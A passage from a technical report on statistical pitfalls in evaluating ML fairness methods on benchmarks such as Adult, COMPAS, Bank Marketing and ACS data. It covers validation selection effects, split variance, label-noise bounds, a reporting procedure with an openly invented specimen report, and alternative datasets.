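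An unlucky choice shows up on a separate test split, because the gap goes back up. But Setting 2 would also get an excellent test score, because the test labels normally contain the same kinds of errors as the validation labels.

### Does the gap grow on fresh data?

Cruz and colleagues publish validation and test scores side by side, which makes the selection effect visible. Their method, FairGBM, trains gradient boosted trees while penalising differences in error rates. The results below come from the newer census income data, with 1.6 million rows, and from more than 500,000 bank account applications, 1% of them fraudulent, because they didn't use any of this report's three datasets. They used 60% of the census rows for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

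A fairness score of 100% means that a model misses high earners at the same rate for men and women in the census data, or wrongly blocks applicants at the same rate across age groups in the fraud data. These figures are averages for models chosen with α = 0.75.

| Method | Census, validation | Census, test | Fraud, validation | Fraud, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 99.5% | 99.3% | 89.3% | 87.5% |
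| Ordinary boosted trees | 75.0% | 74.6% | 58.0% | 66.6% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 94.4% | 93.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Grid search | 66.4% | 65.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Random search | 41.4% | 41.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% |

(The last three methods retrain boosted trees with different penalties or weights.)

The census scores barely changed, as expected with about 320,000 people in the validation split. The same share of Communities and Crime is 399 towns, so these results are weak evidence of how far a score would fall there. In the fraud data, ordinary boosted trees scored 8.6 points higher on the test split than on validation, the opposite of what a selection effect would produce. Those scores had standard deviations of 9 points on validation and 15 on test, so a single comparison can show a rise or a fall.

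Cruz and colleagues trained 100 models per method, then 1,000 times drew 20 of them at random and picked the best on validation. The standard deviations across these repeats show how much the results depend on which settings were tried, but not on which rows were in the validation and test sets, because every repeat used the same rows.

Each method was given the same amount of training, but exponentiated gradient and grid search train ten models for each candidate, so they had 10 candidates to choose from while FairGBM had 100. Reporting results on test data removes the benefit of a lucky validation score, but a search over more candidates can still find a setting that really is better.

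### Constraints that hold in training and fail later

Some methods adjust the penalty automatically until the training data satisfy a constraint, such as a gap of at most 0.05. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) point out that new data are likely to violate such a constraint slightly. The classifier has many parameters and can fit the quirks of the training rows, including the few positives in a small group.

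Cotter and colleagues describe training as a game between two players. One adjusts the classifier to minimise its errors plus a penalty for violating the constraint. The other raises the penalty when the classifier violates the constraint and lowers it when the classifier satisfies the constraint by a margin. Normally both players use the same rows, but Cotter and colleagues give the training split to the first player and the validation split to the second, so the classifier can't satisfy the constraint just by memorising the rows used to check it.

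For idealised versions of this procedure, they prove a limit on how much the violation can differ between the validation split and new data. The limit depends on the size of the validation split and the number of constraints, but not on the complexity of the classifier. It shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of validation rows, so it guarantees little when a constraint concerns only a handful of people.

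In a test on simulated data, the constraint violation differed less between training and test data with the two-split version, which also satisfied the constraint better on the test data. It was less accurate than a version that used both splits for everything, probably because the classifier had fewer rows to learn from. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that a method can still overfit the validation split. Wrong labels in that split would also make the second player enforce the wrong constraint.

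A stricter approach is to leave a safety margin. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2022), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, reformulate constraints so that they hold in the population with a probability the user chooses. A simplified calculation shows what this costs with small groups. To be about 95% sure that a signed gap is below 0.05 when the standard error is 0.03, the measured gap must be below:

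0.05 − 1.645 × 0.03 ≈ 0.00

The standard error for the two age groups in Bank Marketing is 0.075, which would put the limit at −0.07. To give that assurance, the classifier would have to clearly favour the disadvantaged group in the sample. No classifier could meet a limit on gaps in both directions.

### How much do results vary between splits and seeds?

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) remark in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* that earlier work seemed not to have mentioned this variation. They ran fairness methods and ordinary classifiers on ten random splits of five datasets, including Adult, with two thirds of the rows used for training. No method was both fairest and most accurate on all the datasets. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, a method that trains with fairness constraints had perhaps the best balance of fairness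 and accuracy, but its ratio of positive prediction rates varied so much between splits that they hesitated to recommend it.

Han and colleagues published results for ordinary neural networks trained without any fairness method. They ran each combination of dataset and attribute ten times, changing both the split and the random seed, which determines the network's starting values, among other things. The last two columns below, calculated from their standard deviations, show how large a difference between two methods would have to be to exceed about 95% of chance differences, if both methods varied as much as these networks and their runs were independent.

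| Gap, in percentage points | Mean | Standard deviation | Difference needed, one run each | Difference needed, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex, demographic parity | 16.7 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Adult, sex, equal opportunity | 7.9 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Adult, race, equal opportunity | 8.8 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Bank Marketing, age, demographic parity | 10.9 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| Bank Marketing, age, equal opportunity | 6.2 | 4.9 | 13.6 | 4.3 |

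If each method is run only once, even one that eliminated the equal opportunity gap by sex in Adult would be barely distinguishable from chance variation. The accuracy of the same networks varied by only 0.3 points, so researchers can measure quite precisely how much accuracy a fairness method loses even when its effect on fairness is unclear.

Most of the variation in equal opportunity on Adult may come from which people are in the test split. With a 20% split, sampling alone would give a standard error of about 2.9 points, the same as the standard deviation Han and colleagues found.

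The last row is more worrying. Even if a classifier treated the two age groups identically, chance would produce an average gap of about 6 points with a standard deviation of 4.5, as calculated earlier. Han and colleagues got an average of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 4.9. Their age groups and split may differ from the ones in this calculation, but there may be no equal opportunity gap for a fairness method to remove. Han and colleagues advise against using Bank Marketing to assess fairness methods because its gaps vary so much, and recommend Adult for both sex and race.

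#### Preprocessing

Researchers also have to choose how to prepare the data. Friedler and colleagues compared results on data that kept all the categories of a sensitive attribute and on data that merged them into two. For one pre-processing method, merging consistently made support vector machines (classifiers that separate the classes with a boundary as far as possible from both) more accurate. Merging had little effect on the accuracy of the other classifiers, and it affected fairness less than accuracy.

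The software that accompanies *Bias Begins with Data* lets users keep all of a dataset's columns or only the essential ones, handle missing values in three ways, and define the positive label in two. Users can also choose whether to combine sensitive attributes, merge an attribute's categories, and convert text categories to numbers. These options allow up to 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 versions of a dataset, although some would be identical. The paper cites earlier studies, including one by its first author, Jan Simson, in which apparently minor choices like these substantially affected fairness results.

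A researcher who tried several prepared versions of the data and reported the best result would again be selecting among noisy results, even if the method itself had only one setting. Differences in preparation also make it risky to copy a baseline from another paper. Han and colleagues list earlier papers whose reported accuracies on Adult differ by up to 17 points, though some of that gap must come from the papers' different methods.

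### Do published differences exceed this variation?

Some differences between methods are clearly larger than the noise. On the census data, which had a very large test split, FairGBM scored 99.3% for fairness on the test set and exponentiated gradient scored 93.8%, with standard deviations below 1 point and nearly the same accuracy.

On smaller datasets, reported improvements often can't be clearly distinguished from chance. With 10% of women's labels wrong, Wang and colleagues' peer loss narrowed the fairness gap on Adult by 2.5 points. If their results varied as much as Han and colleagues' equal opportunity gaps, ten independent runs per method could only just distinguish an improvement of that size from chance.

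*Bias Begins with Data*, the broadest comparison, tests seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, with five splits and seeds each, for 5,440 models. A large share of the methods' effects were changes of 0.01 or less. The ranking of the methods varied considerably, and none was consistently the best.

That instability could have two causes. A method may suit some datasets better than others, and the paper supports this by predicting part of the variation from the datasets' characteristics. The other possible cause is chance, which decides the order when several methods' scores differ by less than 0.01. A ranking treats a difference of 0.001 the same as one of 0.1, so it makes the results look less stable than the scores are.

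Han and colleagues report that, across their 45,079 runs, the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy came from HSIC, a method that penalises statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. HSIC did particularly well on tabular data. They tried 15 penalty strengths for HSIC and 10 for one of its competitors. They describe only a training set and a test set, so anyone who picks the best setting from their plots is choosing on test results. But the five extra settings would give HSIC only a slight advantage. With a standard error of 0.05 and no real differences between settings, the smallest of 15 gaps is on average just 0.01 lower than the smallest of 10.

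#### Is most of the unfairness itself just variation?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that most common benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, and that papers report larger gaps because they examine only a few models.

For each of ten splits, they trained 101 models on resampled versions of the training data and counted how many predicted "yes" (B₁) and "no" (B₀) for each person in the test set. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the B models agree about that person:

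self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The score is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, about half the defendants scored below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the models were almost evenly split. In Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women, probably because so few women have a positive label that the models nearly always agree on "no" for them.

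Cooper and colleagues then took a vote of the 101 models and made no prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75, which happened when fewer than 87 models agreed. Nearly all the gaps became small, but Adult was one of two exceptions.

The approach makes no prediction for the hardest cases. On Adult, the majority vote would have been wrong for close to 40% of the people without a prediction, while an average single forest was wrong for 17% of all people. A small gap among those who get a prediction doesn't show that the others would be treated fairly. But some gaps were already small before this step. On COMPAS, single logistic regressions had an average difference in FPR of only 2.1 points between white and non-white defendants.

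Averaging over models can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Han and colleagues also averaged over ten splits and seeds and still found an equal opportunity gap of 20 points by race in COMPAS. The discrepancy may come partly from how Cooper and colleagues calculated their rates. They report that single forests missed 5.3% of high-earning women and 11.6% of high-earning men in Adult, whereas Ceccon and colleagues' logistic regression missed 47% and 39%. Cooper and colleagues' figures make sense as shares of all women and all men. Dividing them by the proportions who are high earners, 11% of women and 31% of men, gives 48% and 37%, very close to Ceccon and colleagues' results. If so, the forests miss high-earning women about 11 points more often than high-earning men, whereas the published figures show them missing the men 6 points more often. The COMPAS rates would be too low for the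 same reason.

There is better support for the narrower claim that choosing among a few models is a poor way to measure a method. The error rate for each group varied widely between models trained on slightly different data.

### Do repeated splits solve the problem?

Many papers already repeat their experiments, which arguably removes most of the random error. Ten independent runs cut the standard error by a factor of about three. Comparing two methods on the same splits helps further, because a difficult test split tends to affect both. If their equal opportunity gaps by sex in Adult had a correlation of 0.8, ten runs could detect a difference of about 1.1 points instead of 2.5. If the researcher chooses settings on the validation split in each run and reports only test results, the selection effect doesn't inflate the average.

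The reported gap will still tend to be too small if the researcher averages repeated measurements and then picks the setting with the best average test result. In the example with 20 equally unfair settings, averaging ten independent measurements would reduce the standard error from 0.05 to 0.016, but the smallest average gap would still be about 0.07, compared with a true gap of 0.10.

An average over splits also describes a training procedure, not the single classifier that a bank or agency would use. Tuning on each split may select a different hyperparameter setting, and the resulting classifiers may favor different groups.

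Repeating the split can't correct wrong labels or add new people, since every split draws on the same file. If clients under 25 or over 60 make deposits at the overall rate, Bank Marketing contains only about 234 depositors from this group. Ten test splits of 20% would contain about 470 in total, but many would be the same people counted more than once. Treating all 470 as different people gives a standard error of 0.023 for a TPR of 0.5. With only 234 depositors, the standard error for new clients can't fall below about 0.033, however many times a researcher reshuffles the data.

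## How should disparities on these datasets be reported?

Researchers can give readers enough information to judge how much a result is affected by problems that can't be fixed in the data, such as having too few depositors in Bank Marketing or not knowing which people in Adult under-reported their income. Most of this information fits into a paragraph and two small tables.

### A reporting procedure

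1. Give the dataset's version, its number of rows, the cut-off for the positive label and any columns removed. The name isn't enough, even for newer data. ACSIncome, a census-based replacement for Adult, has 1,599,229 rows according to Ding and colleagues, while Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, list 1,664,500.

2. Define the groups before training anything. Defrance and colleagues measured how far the most extreme group's average prediction was from the overall average. For the same ordinary classifier, the difference was 4.6% with two groups, 17% with several attributes taken one at a time, and 48% with the attributes combined. A researcher who picks the grouping after seeing such figures can pick the result.

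3. For the training, validation and test splits, give the number of positive and negative labels in each group. Readers can then work out the standard errors themselves.

4. Report every group's rates with intervals, not only the largest gap. Intervals are often missing. In a review of fairness evaluations in hiring, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox selects the groups with the largest and most significant gaps for display, which helps with exploring results. A report needs the other groups too, because readers can't otherwise tell how many comparisons produced the striking ones.

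5. Mark undefined rates as undefined, and state how large a gap the test could have detected. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for medical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. It also warns that an estimate from too little data isn't evidence of equal treatment.

6. Repeat the experiment over several splits, choosing the settings on the validation data each time, and compare methods on the same test rows.

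7. Work out how many wrong labels would reverse the conclusion.

### Comparing two classifiers

To claim that a method reduces a gap is to compare two classifiers. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study a similar comparison, between a classifier and its updated version. In one of their examples, the old classifier has a TPR of 0.50 in both groups and the new one has 0.50 and 0.55, so the true gap grows by 5 points. With 500 positives in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured absolute gap grows by only 3 points on average, because chance inflates the old classifier's measured gap, which should be zero, much more than the new one's. With two groups, reporting signed gaps avoids this error.

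Ceross and Zhu also want researchers to state how small a change would count as no change. The interval method also needs to be fixed in advance. When they switched from one standard bootstrap interval to another of the same width in one set of 2,000 simulated audits, correct conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 43. A researcher who tried both and reported the more decisive one would be wrong more often.

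### How much label error would reverse the result?

If wrong labels are random among people with the same true label, the formulas for an observed TPR show their effect. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, avoid that assumption by calculating the best and worst cases. Suppose a group has P recorded positives, of whom the classifier finds T, and another k members are really positive but have a negative label. Then:

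T / (P + k) ≤ true TPR ≤ (T + k) / (P + k)

The classifier missed all the hidden positives at the lower limit and found them all at the upper one.

On Adult, a paper can report how hidden high earners would change the gap it finds, because under-reported income hides high earners but doesn't create them. A 20% test split contains about 2,020 high-earning men and 360 high-earning women. At the true positive rates of Ceccon and colleagues' logistic regression, 0.61 for men and 0.53 for women, the gap is 0.08. It would disappear if another 305 men, 4.7% of the men in the split, were hidden high earners and the classifier had missed them all. If instead 36 women were hidden high earners and the classifier had missed them all, the gap would grow to 0.13.

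Both cases are extreme. If the classifier found hidden high earners as often as recorded ones, the TPRs wouldn't change. But people just above $50,000 are probably harder to identify than other high earners, so the true TPRs may lie somewhere in between. Reporting the numbers lets readers judge.

Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, where some people had argued that the racial gaps in error rates merely reflect different rates of reoffending. They supposed that white defendants really reoffended as often as the records show for Black defendants, but that more of them escaped arrest. In that case, 12% of the white defendants would be reoffenders missing from the records. Under most ways of dividing these people between high-risk and low-risk predictions, the true disparities would be larger than the recorded ones. For simplicity, the analysis treats Black defendants' labels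 as correct and assumes that nobody is wrongly labelled as a reoffender, but the paper's supplement extends the results to cases where one group's labels aren't assumed correct.

### A specimen report

Suppose an abstract claims that a new method reduces the equal opportunity gap by age on Bank Marketing from 14 points to 1, an 89% improvement, while lowering accuracy by only 0.3 points. The results in this example are invented, but the group sizes are real.

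A full report would first say that the data are the 45,211-row version without the call-length column, and that a deposit is the positive label. It would define the groups as clients aged 25 to 60 and everyone else, and describe the design: ten random 60/20/20 splits, stratified by group and label. Then it would give the counts:

| Clients | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 60, deposit | 3,034 | 1,011 | 1,011 |
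| 25 to 60, no deposit | 22,894 | 7,632 | 7,632 |
| Others, deposit | 140 | 47 | 47 |
| Others, no deposit | 1,057 | 353 | 353 |

The results for the first test split, with 95% intervals in brackets, are:

| | Ordinary classifier | With the fairness method |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, 25 to 60 | 505/1,011 = 50% (47 to 53) | 445/1,011 = 44% (41 to 47) |
| TPR, others | 17/47 = 36% (24 to 50) | 20/47 = 43% (30 to 57) |
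| TPR gap, in points | 14 (−1 to 26) | 1 (−13 to 15) |
| FPR, 25 to 60 | 2.0% (1.7 to 2.3) | 1.5% (1.3 to 1.8) |
| FPR, others | 2.0% (1.0 to 4.0) | 4.0% (2.4 to 6.6) |
| Positive predictions, 25 to 60 | 7.6% (7.1 to 8.2) | 6.5% (6.0 to 7.0) |
| Positive predictions, others | 6.0% (4.1 to 8.8) | 8.5% (6.1 to 11.6) |
| Precision, 25 to 60 | 77% (73 to 80) | 79% (76 to 83) |
| Precision, others | 71% (51 to 85) | 59% (42 to 74) |
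| Accuracy | 92.3% | 92.0% |

(Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right.)

The method found three more depositors in the smaller group and 60 fewer in the larger one, so about half of the narrowing of the gap came from worse results for clients aged 25 to 60. Readers can't tell this from the 89% in the abstract.

The change in the gap is also uncertain. Suppose that among the 47 depositors in the smaller group, the method found eight whom the ordinary classifier had missed and missed five whom the classifier had found. If the corresponding counts in the larger group were 30 and 90, the gap changed by −12 points, with an interval from −27 to 3. Treating the two sets of predictions as separate samples would widen the margin of error from 15 points to 20, so it is worth comparing them client by client.

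The remaining items can be reported in a few sentences. Over the ten splits, the signed gap averaged 9 points (standard deviation 7) for the ordinary classifier and 5 points (standard deviation 8) with the method. The gap narrowed in six splits, and no rates were undefined. A single split would have an 80% chance of detecting a TPR gap of about 21 points, so it could easily miss a 10-point gap.

Six label errors could reverse the result. If six of the eight depositors whom only the fairness method found hadn't opened deposits, the fairness method's gap would be 10 points and the ordinary classifier's would be 8. A bank is unlikely to get 6 of 47 deposits wrong, so sampling is a bigger worry than label noise here. In Adult or Communities and Crime, the same calculation could give much more reason to worry about label noise.

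An accurate abstract would state that the experiment couldn't establish whether the method narrows the gap, and that the method lowered the true positive rate for clients aged 25 to 60 by 6 points.

### Why one metric isn't enough

In the specimen, the TPR gap nearly vanished while the gap in precision grew from 6 points to 21. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that such movements are partly a matter of arithmetic. For two groups A and B and any classifier:

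E × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)] = w₁ΔPPV + w₀ΔFOR + (PPV − FOR) × (v₁ΔTPR + v₀ΔFPR)

PPV is another name for precision. FOR, the false omission rate, is the share of negative predictions that should have been positive. Each Δ is Group A's rate minus Group B's. E is the mean squared error after replacing every positive prediction with the overall PPV and every negative one with the overall FOR. The weights w and v are larger for categories that contain many people and a good mix of both groups.

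Elzayn and Goldin call the left-hand side the total unfairness budget. It depends on how inaccurate the classifier is and how differently the labels are distributed between groups. In the earlier forty-person example, E is 0.139 and the difference in brackets is 0.330, so the budget is 0.046. The PPV and FOR gaps account for 0.037 of it, and the TPR and FPR gaps for only 0.009. If a method closed the TPR and FPR gaps without changing E, the PPV and FOR gaps would have to account for the whole 0.046. A paper that reported only equalized odds would leave those gaps out and make the method look completely successful.

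They tested this on Adult, with groups defined by sex, and on Bank Marketing, with clients divided at age 25, as well as on COMPAS and German Credit. First they trained four kinds of classifier on growing numbers of input columns. As accuracy improved, total unfairness fell roughly as the identity predicts. Then they applied fairness methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to lower accuracy, which increased total unfairness. A logistic regression with a penalty for unequal average scores among people with the same label showed the same pattern. As the penalty rose, the differences in average score shrank, but people with the same score had increasingly different rates of positive labels in the two groups.

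The budget isn't a good overall fairness score, though, because it adds signed gaps, so unfairness in opposite directions cancels out. Both age groups in the specimen have a base rate of 11.7%, which makes the budget almost zero despite the ordinary classifier's TPR gap of 14 points. The budget also gives small groups little weight. The identity holds for the recorded labels whether or not they are correct, so it can't be used to detect label noise. The identity is a good reason to report precision alongside the TPR, FPR and rate of positive predictions, but not to replace them with one total.

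### Would other datasets be better?

Ding and colleagues' replacements for Adult come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large, compulsory annual survey. The five tasks are to predict income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. The national versions for 2018 have about 620,000 to 2.3 million rows, and researchers can also use separate data for each state and for each year from 2014 to 2018.

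The same methods performed differently in different states. One pre-processing method reduced the demographic parity gap between white and Black people by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. A post-processing method lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. A classifier adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state could violate it in another, although gaps stayed stable when a classifier trained on 2014 data made predictions for later years. A single table like Adult can't show how results vary across states or years.

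A larger sample makes the estimate of a disparity more precise but doesn't remove the disparity. The TPR gap between white and Black people was 11.5 points on the reconstructed Adult and 14.8 on ACSIncome, which has 32 times as many rows.

The ACS tasks also don't solve the label problem. Defrance and colleagues write that these data have no label bias, which seems too strong for ACSIncome, since the incomes come from survey answers. Their other dataset addresses the problem more directly, with two labels for each of 856 school pupils. One is human annotators' prediction of the pupil's performance, which is probably biased, and the other is the actual result. They trained classifiers on the human predictions and tested them against both labels. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the actual results, where fairer predictions also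 tended to be more accurate. If that holds elsewhere, tests on biased labels could favour the wrong methods. But this is one small dataset, and a 20% test split would contain only about 171 pupils.

*Bias Begins with Data* introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with fixed default preparation. It treats different versions of a dataset as separate entries. For researchers who can't test on everything, it offers smaller collections, including one of five datasets, chosen so that the effects of fairness methods on them are as weakly correlated as possible. That is a better reason to choose a dataset than its popularity. Still, nearly 60% of the datasets are from the United States, and the older ones keep their original labels, including any errors in them.

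Researchers can also use new and old datasets side by side. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that is trained in advance on artificial tables and then makes predictions on a new table without further training. The model was tested on 120 ACS tasks, one for each combination of the five problems, three attributes and eight states. Results for 12 tasks from six older datasets, including Adult, were reported separately. Compared with a leading model of the same kind, the version with the strongest fairness penalty had a 51% smaller demographic parity gap on the ACS tasks and an 89% smaller one on the older datasets. A paper that used only the older datasets would have reported only the larger reduction. The results varied so much that the difference between the two reductions may not be real, but reporting both lets readers see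 it.

Groups can still be small here, because Kenfack and colleagues used only 3,500 to 12,000 rows per task, with 20% for testing. Maine is one of the eight states, and about 2% of its people are Black. If a state's sample has that share, the test split contains between 14 and 48 Black people. The paper reports averages and standard deviations, but not the number of people in each group.

| | Wrong labels | Small groups | Arbitrary groups and cut-offs |
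|---|---|---|---|
| ACS tasks | remain for self-reported income | much rarer nationally, but can return within states | groups remain; income cut-offs can vary |
| School data with two labels | partly measurable | remain | remain |
| FairGround | remain | remain | fixed by default, but still arbitrary |
| 120 ACS tasks plus older data | remain | can return in small samples | remain, but are the same across the ACS tasks |

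### Should researchers keep using the old datasets?

In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) describe an emerging consensus that researchers should avoid Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as benchmarks unless they can justify using them. Replacements can be hard to find. Legast and colleagues searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for European data that were recent, freely available and suited to their task. Only a set of Portuguese school records qualified, and an ordinary classifier trained on it already had almost no gap between boys and girls in positive predictions or TPR.

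There are reasonable arguments for keeping the old datasets. Hundreds of papers have used Adult, so a new result on it seems easy to compare with earlier ones. The files are small enough for researchers without much computing power. Their flaws can even make them useful as difficult tests, such as whether a method handles seven high-crime towns sensibly.

Comparability with earlier results is a weaker reason to keep using Adult than it seems, because papers use such different versions of the dataset that a fair comparison usually requires running the older method again. Running both methods on an ACS task as well then adds little work. ACS data are free, and a researcher can limit the computation by using one state or a random sample, provided the groups stay large enough.

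The stress-test argument is better, but it supports a narrower use. Communities and Crime is good for checking whether software marks an undefined TPR correctly, and researchers can use Bank Marketing to check whether a method overreacts to noise in a small group. Testing whether a method copes with wrong labels requires some labels that are known to be wrong, so researchers have to add errors themselves or use data with two labels for each record. They can run all of these tests without treating the size of a gap on the old data as evidence that a method makes classifiers fairer in general.
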